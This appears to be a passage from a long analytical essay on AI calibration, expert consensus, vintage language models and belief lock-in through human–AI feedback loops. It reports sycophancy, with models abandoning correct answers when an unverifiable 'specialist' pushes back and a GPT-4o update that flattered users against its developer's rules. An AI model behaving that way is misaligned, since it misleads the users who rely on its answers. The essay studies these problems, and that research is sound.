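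The description of the source also mattered. On a related set of questions, GPT-5.6-terra changed 13.6% of its answers when the source was described as a specialist, 9.2% when the description added that the specialist "may be wrong", and 15.2% when the source was said to have answered similar questions correctly before. Considering a source's reliability is reasonable in principle, but the model had no way to check the description in this experiment, so anyone who typed the word "specialized" could gain some influence over its answer.

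Tang and Lin told models to change an answer only if the passage supported the change. Across three older models, this cut the number of correct answers they abandoned from 171 to 76. The instruction helped much less when the other assistant gave a short argument, and made no significant difference for the four newer models. The "expert" was always another AI assistant, so the study doesn't show how models would respond to a named doctor or a professional body.

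### Is it reassuring when several answers agree?

People sometimes check a model's answer by asking it the same question several times or by asking several models. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examined a system that collects eight answers from one model to each medical exam question and looks for more evidence if they differ. With the small model Qwen3-8B, all eight initial answers agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a standard test, but the unanimous answer was wrong in 100 of those 746 cases (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a much harder test, the model was unanimous on 29% of the questions and wrong on 79% of those.

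The eight answers are no more independent than studies that share a faulty instrument, because they all come from one model trained on one body of text. Miller requires a consensus to rest on several kinds of evidence, so this sort of agreement would not qualify.

Models from different companies should be somewhat more independent, though Wang and colleagues did not test whether they make the same mistakes. But developers train them on much of the same public text, so an error that is widespread in the medical literature could easily reach all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of researchers who had each examined the question.

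Wang and colleagues found that challenging a unanimous answer was more informative than counting votes. They had the system search for evidence against the answer and then asked the model again. Across three sets of exam questions, between 14.0% and 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. On MedQA, an instruction to question the answer changed none of them unless the system also supplied documents. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning that the original may be wrong, but at least 73% of the wrong answers did not change.

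## How confidently should an AI system state today's consensus?

Even if a language model had learned every current expert view, its developers would still have to choose how confidently it should state them. They could train it to repeat whatever official bodies say, to hedge everything because experts have been wrong before, or to judge each claim separately and express as much confidence as the evidence supports.

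### Defer, hedge or judge each claim

An AI system has good reasons to defer to official medical bodies. Such a body can bring together people who have spent their careers on a question and give them a year to argue about the trials. Its advice is public, so anyone can check whether a model has reported it correctly. Deference also protects users from the model's own misreadings of the evidence, which tests show are common.

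But a deferential model repeats the official body's mistakes, including political ones. In South Africa around 2000, President Thabo Mbeki and his health minister questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and the government held back antiretroviral drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths. A chatbot that deferred to the government would have repeated its doubts. Deferring to the World Health Organization would have given the right answer, but the chatbot's developers would have needed some other way of judging the evidence to know which body to trust.

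An AI system that hedges every claim never leaves anyone falsely certain, but it also hides the difference between strong and weak claims. Hedging everything does protect users from errors the system can't detect. For thirty years biologists were as sure that humans have 48 chromosomes as they were of many things that turned out to be true, and a model trained on their textbooks could hardly have known which claim to doubt. But if every claim is hedged, users can't tell that the link between HIV and AIDS is far more secure than the link between butter and heart attacks. South African officials did much the same when they treated the cause of AIDS as an open question, and people died because of that unjustified doubt.

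Judging claims one at a time lets people act on the differences between them, but it also gives the model more ways to go wrong. If the model misreads the evidence, it will give its mistake a confidence level that looks precise. A developer could also slip its own opinions into the model and call them calibrated. Nobody can check the results quickly, because many claims will not be overturned for decades, if ever.

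### What developers have written

Anthropic wants its Claude models to express calibrated confidence. In January 2026 it released *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate some of its own training data.

Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even where this conflicts with "the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It also describes giving "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers" to avoid controversy as epistemic cowardice.

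Anthropic asks Claude not to volunteer opinions on contested political topics by default, and to try to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Anthropic reasons that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that opposing political viewpoints should get equal depth and quality of analysis. This need not produce false balance, because a model can explain the cases for and against a carbon tax with equal care and still say without hedging that burning fossil fuels warms the climate.

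An AI system that presents other perspectives only where experts disagree can omit a correct view when the consensus is wrong. Most American psychiatrists in 1965 agreed that homosexuality was a disorder, so such a system would have had little reason to mention any other view. Requiring calibrated confidence would have helped more, since Evelyn Hooker had published evidence against this view in 1957.

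Users rarely ask Claude for the opinions Anthropic wants it to withhold. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Claude therefore has to answer factual questions on politically sensitive subjects much more often than it has to avoid endorsing a candidate.

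OpenAI's Model Spec contains its rules for ChatGPT and its other models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the approach as "defaulting to objectivity while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a rule for each half: "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also promises "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", which blanket hedging would make harder to find.

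Users can override some of these rules, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity. A user may ask for a one-sided essay, but the model should not drift towards the user's version of the facts because of the conversation's tone. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally use its own background instructions to ChatGPT to compromise objectivity. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises. A question that assumes vaccines cause autism would be an example.

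These documents describe what the companies want, and their models don't always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, against the company's rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several OpenAI models with 596 prompts and found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts also covered 225 parts of the rules, with an average of fewer than three prompts for each, so readers can learn very little about calibration from the totals.

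### What hedging and overconfidence cost

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether a model is calibrated. If it gives a claim a 97% chance of being true and the claim fails, the model may have judged the evidence well and been unlucky. Forecasters therefore score many answers together. A common method takes the squared error. If a model states a confidence of p, its error is (1 − p)² when the claim holds and p² when it fails. If a share q of the claims hold, the average error is

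q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

A model that gives every claim the same confidence cannot avoid the q(1 − q) term. The (p − q)² term is the added penalty for choosing the wrong confidence level.

A logarithmic score penalizes false certainty more heavily. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The table shows both scores for an imagined class of claims, 97% of which hold.

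| Stated confidence | Average squared error | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.166 | 0.52 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| 99.9% | 0.030 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.030 | Unlimited |

A model that says 60% about everything does badly under both squared error and the logarithmic score, and its squared error is nearly six times as large as it needs to be. Saying 100% instead of 97% raises the average squared error by only 0.0009, so a developer who used that score alone would have little reason to discourage it. Under the logarithmic score, a single failure among the claims that the model called certain makes its average penalty infinite.

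The right score depends on what people do with the answers. A wrong answer given as certain does little harm in a pub quiz, but it could do great harm to someone who stops taking a medicine because a chatbot's answer was that it certainly did nothing. The logarithmic score is a better guide for that person.

Distinguishing strong claims from weak ones can matter more than slightly lowering confidence in all of them. Suppose the class consists of 900 claims with a 99% chance of holding and 100 with a 79% chance, for an average of 97%. A model that assigns 97% to every claim has an average squared error of 0.0291. If it assigns 99% to the strong claims and 79% to the weak ones, its error falls to 0.0255. That reduction is four times as large as the one from replacing 100% with 97% for every claim. A developer who responds to past reversals by making every answer slightly less confident would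 miss most of the benefit.

### What should change the estimate

Calibration also means changing an estimate by the right amount when new evidence appears. If a model gives a consensus a 3% chance of being wrong, the odds of error are 3 to 97. The model should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the consensus is wrong than if it is right.

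A scientist who attacks the consensus on podcasts is weak evidence that the consensus is wrong, because most famous consensuses, right or wrong, have at least one such critic. If 88% of mistaken consensuses and 80% of correct ones attract one, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, and learning that a critic exists barely raises the probability of error.

A large, well-run trial that contradicts the consensus is much more informative. Suppose a trial of this quality would contradict the consensus 80% of the time if the consensus were wrong, but only 4% of the time if it were right. The ratio is then 20, and the odds that the consensus is wrong rise to 60 to 97.

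| New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the consensus is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3% |
| One vocal dissenter | 1.1 | 3.3% |
| Ten dissenters who reached their views independently | 2.6 | 7% |
| A national expert board objects | 5 | 13% |
| One strong contrary trial | 20 | 38% |
| Two strong contrary trials with no shared weakness | 400 | 93% |

These ratios are invented, and people could reasonably argue about each one. The ratios for ten dissenters and for two trials also assume that the dissenters, and the trials, are independent of one another. If they aren't, the extra dissenters or the second trial would add little evidence.

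The initial probability that a claim is wrong matters too. If a claim about diet has a 20% chance of being wrong, a contrary trial with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises that to 83%. If the initial chance was 3%, the claim would still be more likely right than wrong after the same trial.

The argument that "they laughed at Galileo" is weak because its only evidence is ridicule. Experts probably laugh at bad ideas more often than good ones, so their ridicule is a slight reason to think the experts are right.

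Galileo himself had much better evidence. In 1610 he saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as the Moon does. This was almost impossible if Ptolemy was right, because in his system Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun and could never look nearly full. But the observation could not show that the Earth moves. Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, and his system predicts the same phases as Copernicus's, so the observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two systems.

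When a user brings up a dissenter, the model should look for anything the dissenter has found that would be surprising if the experts were right. It should take a good argument seriously even from an unpopular person. If the dissenter has found nothing like that, the model has little reason to lower its confidence, even if the user compares the dissenter to Galileo.

### Three sample answers

A model also needs to decide which parts of a question it can answer confidently. In a LessWrong discussion, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, one contributor criticised the habit of being "vaguely both sidesist" and proposed that models separate empirical claims from value judgements. A model can then state the facts firmly and leave the value judgements to the user. It needs to do the same with official advice, which usually combines the two.

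The simplest kind of question is about a basic scientific fact, such as whether HIV causes AIDS. A good answer might read:

> Yes, HIV causes AIDS. Drugs that suppress HIV prevent AIDS, and people who start them early can expect to live nearly as long as anyone else. In Britain, men with severe haemophilia who caught HIV from contaminated blood products died at about ten times the rate of those who didn't. A few scientists have blamed AIDS on other causes, such as recreational drugs, but those causes can't explain the difference in death rates. Doctors advise people with HIV to start treatment straight away. Whether people with HIV should have to tell their partners is a question of ethics and law. The medical answer would change if people whose treatment suppressed the virus kept developing AIDS.

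This answer gives no percentage, because "99.9%" would tell most readers nothing useful and might make some of them dwell on the other 0.1%. People normally express very high confidence with a plain "yes". The answer does not claim 100% certainty, since it also describes a result that would count against it.

A clinical recommendation needs more qualification. Suppose a woman of 42 with no special risk asks whether she should have regular mammograms:

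> Screening in your forties probably prevents some deaths from breast cancer (about a 90% chance), but the benefit is small. In a large British trial, women offered yearly screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer over about 11 years, or roughly 4 fewer deaths per 10,000 women. The margin of error ran from 34% fewer deaths to 4% more. Screening also causes false alarms and leads some women to be treated for cancers that would never have harmed them. A US task force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40, while Britain's health service starts at about 50. Your choice depends on how you weigh a small chance of avoiding an early death against a larger chance of unnecessary tests. A strong family history would make screening more worthwhile, while a larger trial that found no reduction in deaths would weaken the case for it.

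The "nine in ten" comes partly from arithmetic. If this trial were the only evidence, and one started with no opinion either way, its margin of error would imply about a 95% chance of some benefit. Lowering that to 90% to allow for flaws in the trial is a judgement, and another careful reader might choose 85%.

A model that deferred to national bodies would give American and British women different answers without explaining why. The two bodies could interpret the trials the same way and still disagree, because they may weigh false alarms and cost differently. A user who is given only the recommendation can't tell whether she shares the priorities behind it.

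The third question mixes facts and values more thoroughly. Someone asks whether their country should bring back the death penalty:

> That depends partly on the evidence and partly on what you think punishment is for. Nobody has good evidence on whether the death penalty deters murder. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed more than thirty years of studies and concluded that the studies could not show whether it lowers the murder rate, raises it or makes no difference. The evidence that courts make mistakes is clearer. A 2014 study estimated that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent. The United Nations General Assembly has repeatedly called on countries to suspend executions, which is a moral and political position rather than a scientific finding. Some people believe that certain murderers deserve to die, while others believe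 a state should never kill a prisoner. If your view depends on deterrence, good evidence about it should matter to you, but it would not settle the disagreement between those two groups.

This answer confidently describes the evidence on deterrence as poor, not as evenly balanced. It would be false balance to present a study claiming that executions save lives beside one denying it, as if both had established something.

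The answer takes no side on the moral question, as Anthropic's rule on unsolicited opinions requires. If the user then asks which side is right, the model could decline to say or give a view labelled as a moral judgement. A developer can't use scoring to decide which response is better, because no later event will show whether the moral judgement was correct.

### Do readers understand the hedges?

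People often misread expressions of uncertainty. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked colleagues who had agreed to the wording, they said they had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

Defining the words doesn't fully solve the problem. The United Nations climate panel uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested the panel's terms on people in 24 countries, who generally took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. A model could therefore use "very likely" accurately by the panel's definition and still leave its readers with too much doubt.

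In the same study, people understood the terms better when they appeared with numerical ranges, so a model should usually give a number with the term when the uncertainty matters. It should also hedge only the uncertain part. The sample answer on mammograms hedges the size of the benefit but not the existence of false alarms. A general warning that "science can change" would make both sound equally doubtful.

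If a model adds the same warning to every answer, users will reasonably learn to ignore it, because a warning that appears equally often on true and false claims doesn't help them tell the two apart. Users would notice a model's occasional hedges more easily if it stated most basic facts plainly.

Developers could also measure the effect on readers by showing people an answer, asking how likely they now think the claim is, and scoring those estimates instead of the model's. If the model's estimate is 90% and readers come away with 65%, the developers should change the wording.

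### Can a model judge evidence better than experts?

A calibrated model should treat an official body's conclusion as evidence, often the best available, so on most questions it would give the same answer as a model that simply defers to that body. The two would differ mainly when the calibrated model's own reading of the evidence conflicts with the official position.

Suppose an expert body is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a model reading the same evidence is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. The body is right and the model wrong on 14.25% of questions (0.95 × 0.15), and the reverse is true on 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85). When they disagree, the body is therefore right about 77% of the time, so the model should still favour the body's answer but state it with 77% confidence instead of 95%. When they agree, the chance that both are right is about 99%.

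In practice, a model's errors won't be independent of the experts' errors, because the model learns from the experts' own reports and from the same literature they read. Agreement between them is therefore less informative than the calculation suggests. The model's accuracy is also uncertain and will vary by subject. A developer could estimate it by testing the model on questions that experts settled after its training ended, though this will over-represent questions that get settled quickly.

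A model can sometimes point out a problem without claiming better judgement than the experts. It can report that two official bodies disagree, or that a guideline predates an important trial. In the autumn of 2020, a model that mentioned the dexamethasone trial would have been more useful to a doctor than one that only repeated a guideline against steroids for COVID-19.

Accountability is a harder problem. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that Anthropic gives Claude a professional's discretion, even though Claude has no revocable licence and no liability for bad advice. Even if a model judged evidence as well as a doctor, it would not bear responsibility for its mistakes as a doctor does.

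This is a good reason to be cautious about letting models make medical decisions. It is a weaker reason for making them repeat official advice without comment, because users are still the ones harmed when that advice is wrong. A model can name the source of a recommendation, give its own assessment of the evidence, and explain any mismatch between the recommendation and the evidence. The user can then take that explanation to a doctor who is accountable for the decision.

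## Could AI systems make a mistaken consensus harder to overturn?

An AI system that names its sources and points out their weaknesses helps the person who asked. But if millions of people consult the same few systems for years, and developers train the next systems on what those people write, a mistake that experts share today could become harder to correct.

Nobody can yet observe over decades whether AI systems make a mistaken consensus harder to overturn. But several teams have trained models only on old text, which lets researchers study what an AI assistant built while an earlier mistaken consensus still held would have told its users.

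### Assistants from 1913 and 1930

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. Asking a modern model to pretend it is 1913 doesn't work nearly as well. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove what a modern model has learned about later events. Their team at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, and daily.dev lists five versions of it with different cutoff dates.

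| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (numbers adjusted in training) | Training text, in tokens (word fragments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

All this text comes from printed pages, which software has to transcribe from scanned images. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%.

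A model trained this way can only continue a passage, so its developers must teach it to answer questions. Using modern conversations as examples would bring in modern attitudes. Talkie's developers made their examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. However, they also used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter with TypewriterLM. Apart from basic words such as "the", each answer in its training examples could use only words from a single passage published by 1913.

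Later knowledge still gets into models trained on old texts. A 1925 book may carry a preface from a 1960 edition, as The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* points out. TypewriterLM knew that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and Luo and colleagues traced this to a series of American reports on mineral resources. The series began in 1882, and the library catalogue apparently gave that date to later volumes too. Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936.

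Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking the models about 1,744 historical events. By their more lenient standard, TypewriterLM's answers showed some knowledge of about 0.6% of the events after its cutoff, and talkie's of about 0.9%. But TypewriterLM's answers also showed knowledge of only about 20% of the events before its cutoff, and talkie's of 53%, so the leakage rates are low partly because the models' recall is limited. The test also can't detect leaked social values, which matters more here because an attitude slightly too modern for 1913 is harder to notice than a wrong date.

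### What talkie answers

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete sentences on 12 contested moral subjects, including contraception, same-sex relations and women in high political office. The two models gave opposing completions on ten of them. Talkie's completion described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage."

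Ten out of 12 overstates how much the models differ in general, because the team looked for contested subjects and drew four of them from a list of survey questions ranked by how much public opinion had moved. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of its first 300 answers, so the team made it choose.

On five of the eight subjects taken from old Gallup polls, talkie sided with the majority in the earliest available poll. Those polls date from 1936 or later, so they are an imperfect check on a model of 1930. Yakura and colleagues warn that talkie's answers do not show what people in 1930 believed, because printed text over-represents people who could write and get published. A real assistant in 1930 would have had the same bias and would have passed on the opinions of published writers as if they were everyone's.

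Other vintage models reproduce prejudice too. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, warns that his models of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 produce antisemitic statements.

Neither talkie's developers nor Yakura and colleagues report asking it about heredity or continental drift. Most writers of the time took the inheritance of "feeblemindedness" for granted and doubted drift, but their critics were in print too, so a model trained on text from the period could have learned both sides. A user in 1930 who asked such a model a general question would probably have got the majority view, but one who already knew of David Heron's attack on the American pedigrees might have got a useful summary by asking about it.

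Vintage models would also let researchers test calibration without waiting fifty years to see which claims hold up. Researchers could list several hundred claims that textbooks of 1930 treated as settled, ask a vintage model how confident it is in each, and count how many have since failed. Because they already know the outcomes, they would have to choose the claims by a fixed rule. They would also need to separate doubt from ignorance, since a small model may give a claim low confidence only because it never learned the subject.

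### How the feedback loop works

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, use "lock-in" for a state in which a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives disappear. They think AI could cause it through a loop:

1. Developers train a model on what people write and on which answers people prefer.
2. People consult the model, and some of them adopt its view or become more confident in a view they already held.
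3. Those people write and rate answers accordingly.
4. Developers train the next model on this material as if it were independent evidence.

When a model repeats a person's own opinion back to her, she may mistakenly count it twice by treating the repetition as confirmation. The next model then learns from her increased confidence.

Qiu and colleagues make this precise with a group of N members, consisting of one AI system and N − 1 people who don't talk to each other. Everyone repeatedly measures the same quantity, with some random error. The AI combines its own measurements with what the people believe, giving each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁. Each person does the same with the AI's belief, giving it a weight of λ₂. One full trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old information by

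(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the result is exactly 1. If the result is 0.9, information that has circulated 50 times keeps about 0.5% of its original weight, and the group gradually finds the true value. If it is 1.1, the same information counts 117 times as much as it did originally. New measurements arrive at a steady rate and can't keep up with this growth, so the group becomes very sure of an estimate based mainly on early data. In the team's simulations at 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

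"False" here can mean only slightly wrong. With 100 people and equal weights in both directions, the equations imply that the final estimate would typically miss by at most about a tenth of one person's usual measurement error, because the random errors mostly cancel out.

Historical mistakes were worse because people shared them, as with the count of 48 human chromosomes. Biologists dropped that count once they had clearer evidence. In a group above the threshold, that evidence would have had to outweigh 33 years of confidence built up by repetition. The model's most worrying implication is therefore that people might ignore a better method when it arrives, even if AI had nothing to do with the original mistake.

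The result depends on people not realising that the AI has been learning from them. If they knew, they could discount its agreement. Qiu and colleagues note that a large population does not automatically pass the threshold, because people tend to trust each source less as the group grows.

### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert that summarised everyone's views and sent the summary back. On all four subjects, the group ended up close to one extreme. In the most detailed example, opinions began in two camps and were almost identical after 200 rounds.

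The simulation shows that such a loop can remove disagreement, but not that it would do so among real people. One model played everybody, and the researchers instructed the "people" to consult the expert and told them how far to trust it. No new evidence arrived during the rounds, so the simulation could not test whether the group would resist it.

The team then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The team could examine three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, and the trend turned downward at each one. Among the most active 1% of users, variety was lower on all six measures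 after updates, but the difference was statistically significant on only two.

These results are weak evidence of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why variety dropped at the updates, and people may have used the newer versions for different tasks. The measure also tracks which concepts people mention rather than what they think about them. If everyone started asking about abortion, variety would fall even if they disagreed about it as much as ever.

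An earlier project tried to build a test for systems that might avoid moral lock-in. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, collected text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to adapt Meta's Llama 3 to each of nine centuries, in two sizes, making 18 models. Each model stands in for the people of its century, and questionnaires turn its answers into scores on 19 dimensions of value. An AI system then faces three tasks:

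- Follow: match people's values as they change from one century to the next.
- Predict: move closer to the values of later centuries before seeing them.
- Coevolve: talk to the simulated people, who also learn from the system, and avoid holding back their moral progress.

The last task includes the feedback loop, which most tests of AI systems leave out. But the historical models started from Llama 3, which was trained on modern text, so leakage is a far larger problem for them than for talkie.

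A harder problem is that the scoring in Predict and Coevolve treats later values as better. A system in the 1880s that foresaw enthusiasm for eugenics would have predicted correctly but deserved no credit for moral progress. *ProgressGym* can't represent this case well, since each step covers a century and eugenics gained and lost most of its support within one. High scores would show that a system can track or anticipate changing values, but someone would still have to judge which changes were improvements.

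### Why AI might speed up correction

Human institutions have also reinforced errors by repeating them, without AI. Geneticists cited one another on "feeblemindedness", and biologists repeated the wrong human chromosome count. AI makes a mistaken consensus harder to overturn only if it reinforces errors more than it helps people correct them.

An AI system could help most where evidence existed but few people had read it. A system that compared Palmer's 1954 study of stomach bacteria with the papers he cited could have flagged his unsuitable stain in minutes. The psychiatrists who reconsidered homosexuality in 1973 could have asked such a system years earlier what evidence existed about gay people who were not patients, and received a summary of Evelyn Hooker's research.

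Correcting other mistakes required new measurements. Nobody in 1930 could have discovered the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor by reading. An AI system might have suggested where to look, but ships would still have had to go and take the measurements.

Developers can also retrain a model within months, while a profession may take decades to change its views. But retraining does not correct an error if most of the training text still repeats it. A new version also reaches all its users at once, so a fresh mistake can spread as quickly as a correction.

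Qiu and colleagues also list forces that work against lock-in, including human fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without copying humans, but they leave open how these forces would balance against the loop. For example, a model that learns mathematics by having a program check its proofs gets feedback that does not depend on what most people believe, though few disputed questions in medicine or ethics can be checked this way.

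### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Several independent models should help, because an error in one would not reach everyone. In Qiu's equations, suppose that 100 people share one AI system and the loop's multiplier is 1.1. If five separate systems each served and learned from 20 of those people, with the same levels of trust, the multiplier in each group would fall to 0.22 and old information would fade. But this works only if the systems learn from different people. Companies that train on the same public text, and on each other's output, would be running something closer to a single shared system. Giving each user a personal model would not necessarily help either, since one person and one model can form a loop by themselves if the trust between them is high enough.

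If an assistant attached dates to its claims, a user could see that an answer rests on, say, a 2011 review and ask what has happened since. But dating sources accurately is hard, as developers of vintage models have found. TypewriterLM's developers tried to exclude everything after 1913 but still trusted dates that were wrong by decades. Kocur found 13 scans from collections of modern books among his supposedly old documents, none of them identifiable from the archive's date field. An assistant would also have to distinguish the date of a web page from the date of the evidence behind it, which could be much older.

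AI systems also need a way to incorporate new evidence into their answers. Researchers have tested this more directly than the other proposals, at least for single answers. Zeng and colleagues' test with updated guidelines and Wang and colleagues' search for contrary evidence both gave fairly encouraging results, but neither followed answers through several generations of users and models, where lock-in would occur. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments with human subjects, and note that AI companies are best placed to run them because they control the chatbots.

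Developers could also weaken the loop by labelling text and ratings that their models have influenced and giving them less weight in training. In Qiu's equations this lowers λ₁, and halving λ₁ halves the multiplier. The labelling would be difficult, because people rarely know which of their opinions came from a chatbot.

People might be more open to correction if they saw how confident earlier generations were. Yakura and colleagues tested something close to this by randomly assigning 240 people to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked with talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66. In the GPT-5.5 group, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. But the talkie group was not significantly more likely to report reconsidering their own values, though one participant wondered which present beliefs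 future generations will find shocking. Most people seem to have concluded that the past was worse than they had thought, which is easier than concluding that the present may be wrong too.

Supporting minority research can produce evidence that nobody has collected, which better chatbots cannot do. Zollman's network model offers some theoretical support for protecting dissenters, but the ulcer case is a better argument. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of the antibiotics that John Lykoudis gave his patients. An AI assistant in 1965 could have accurately reported that there was no good evidence for his treatment, but that would not have helped doctors find out whether it worked.
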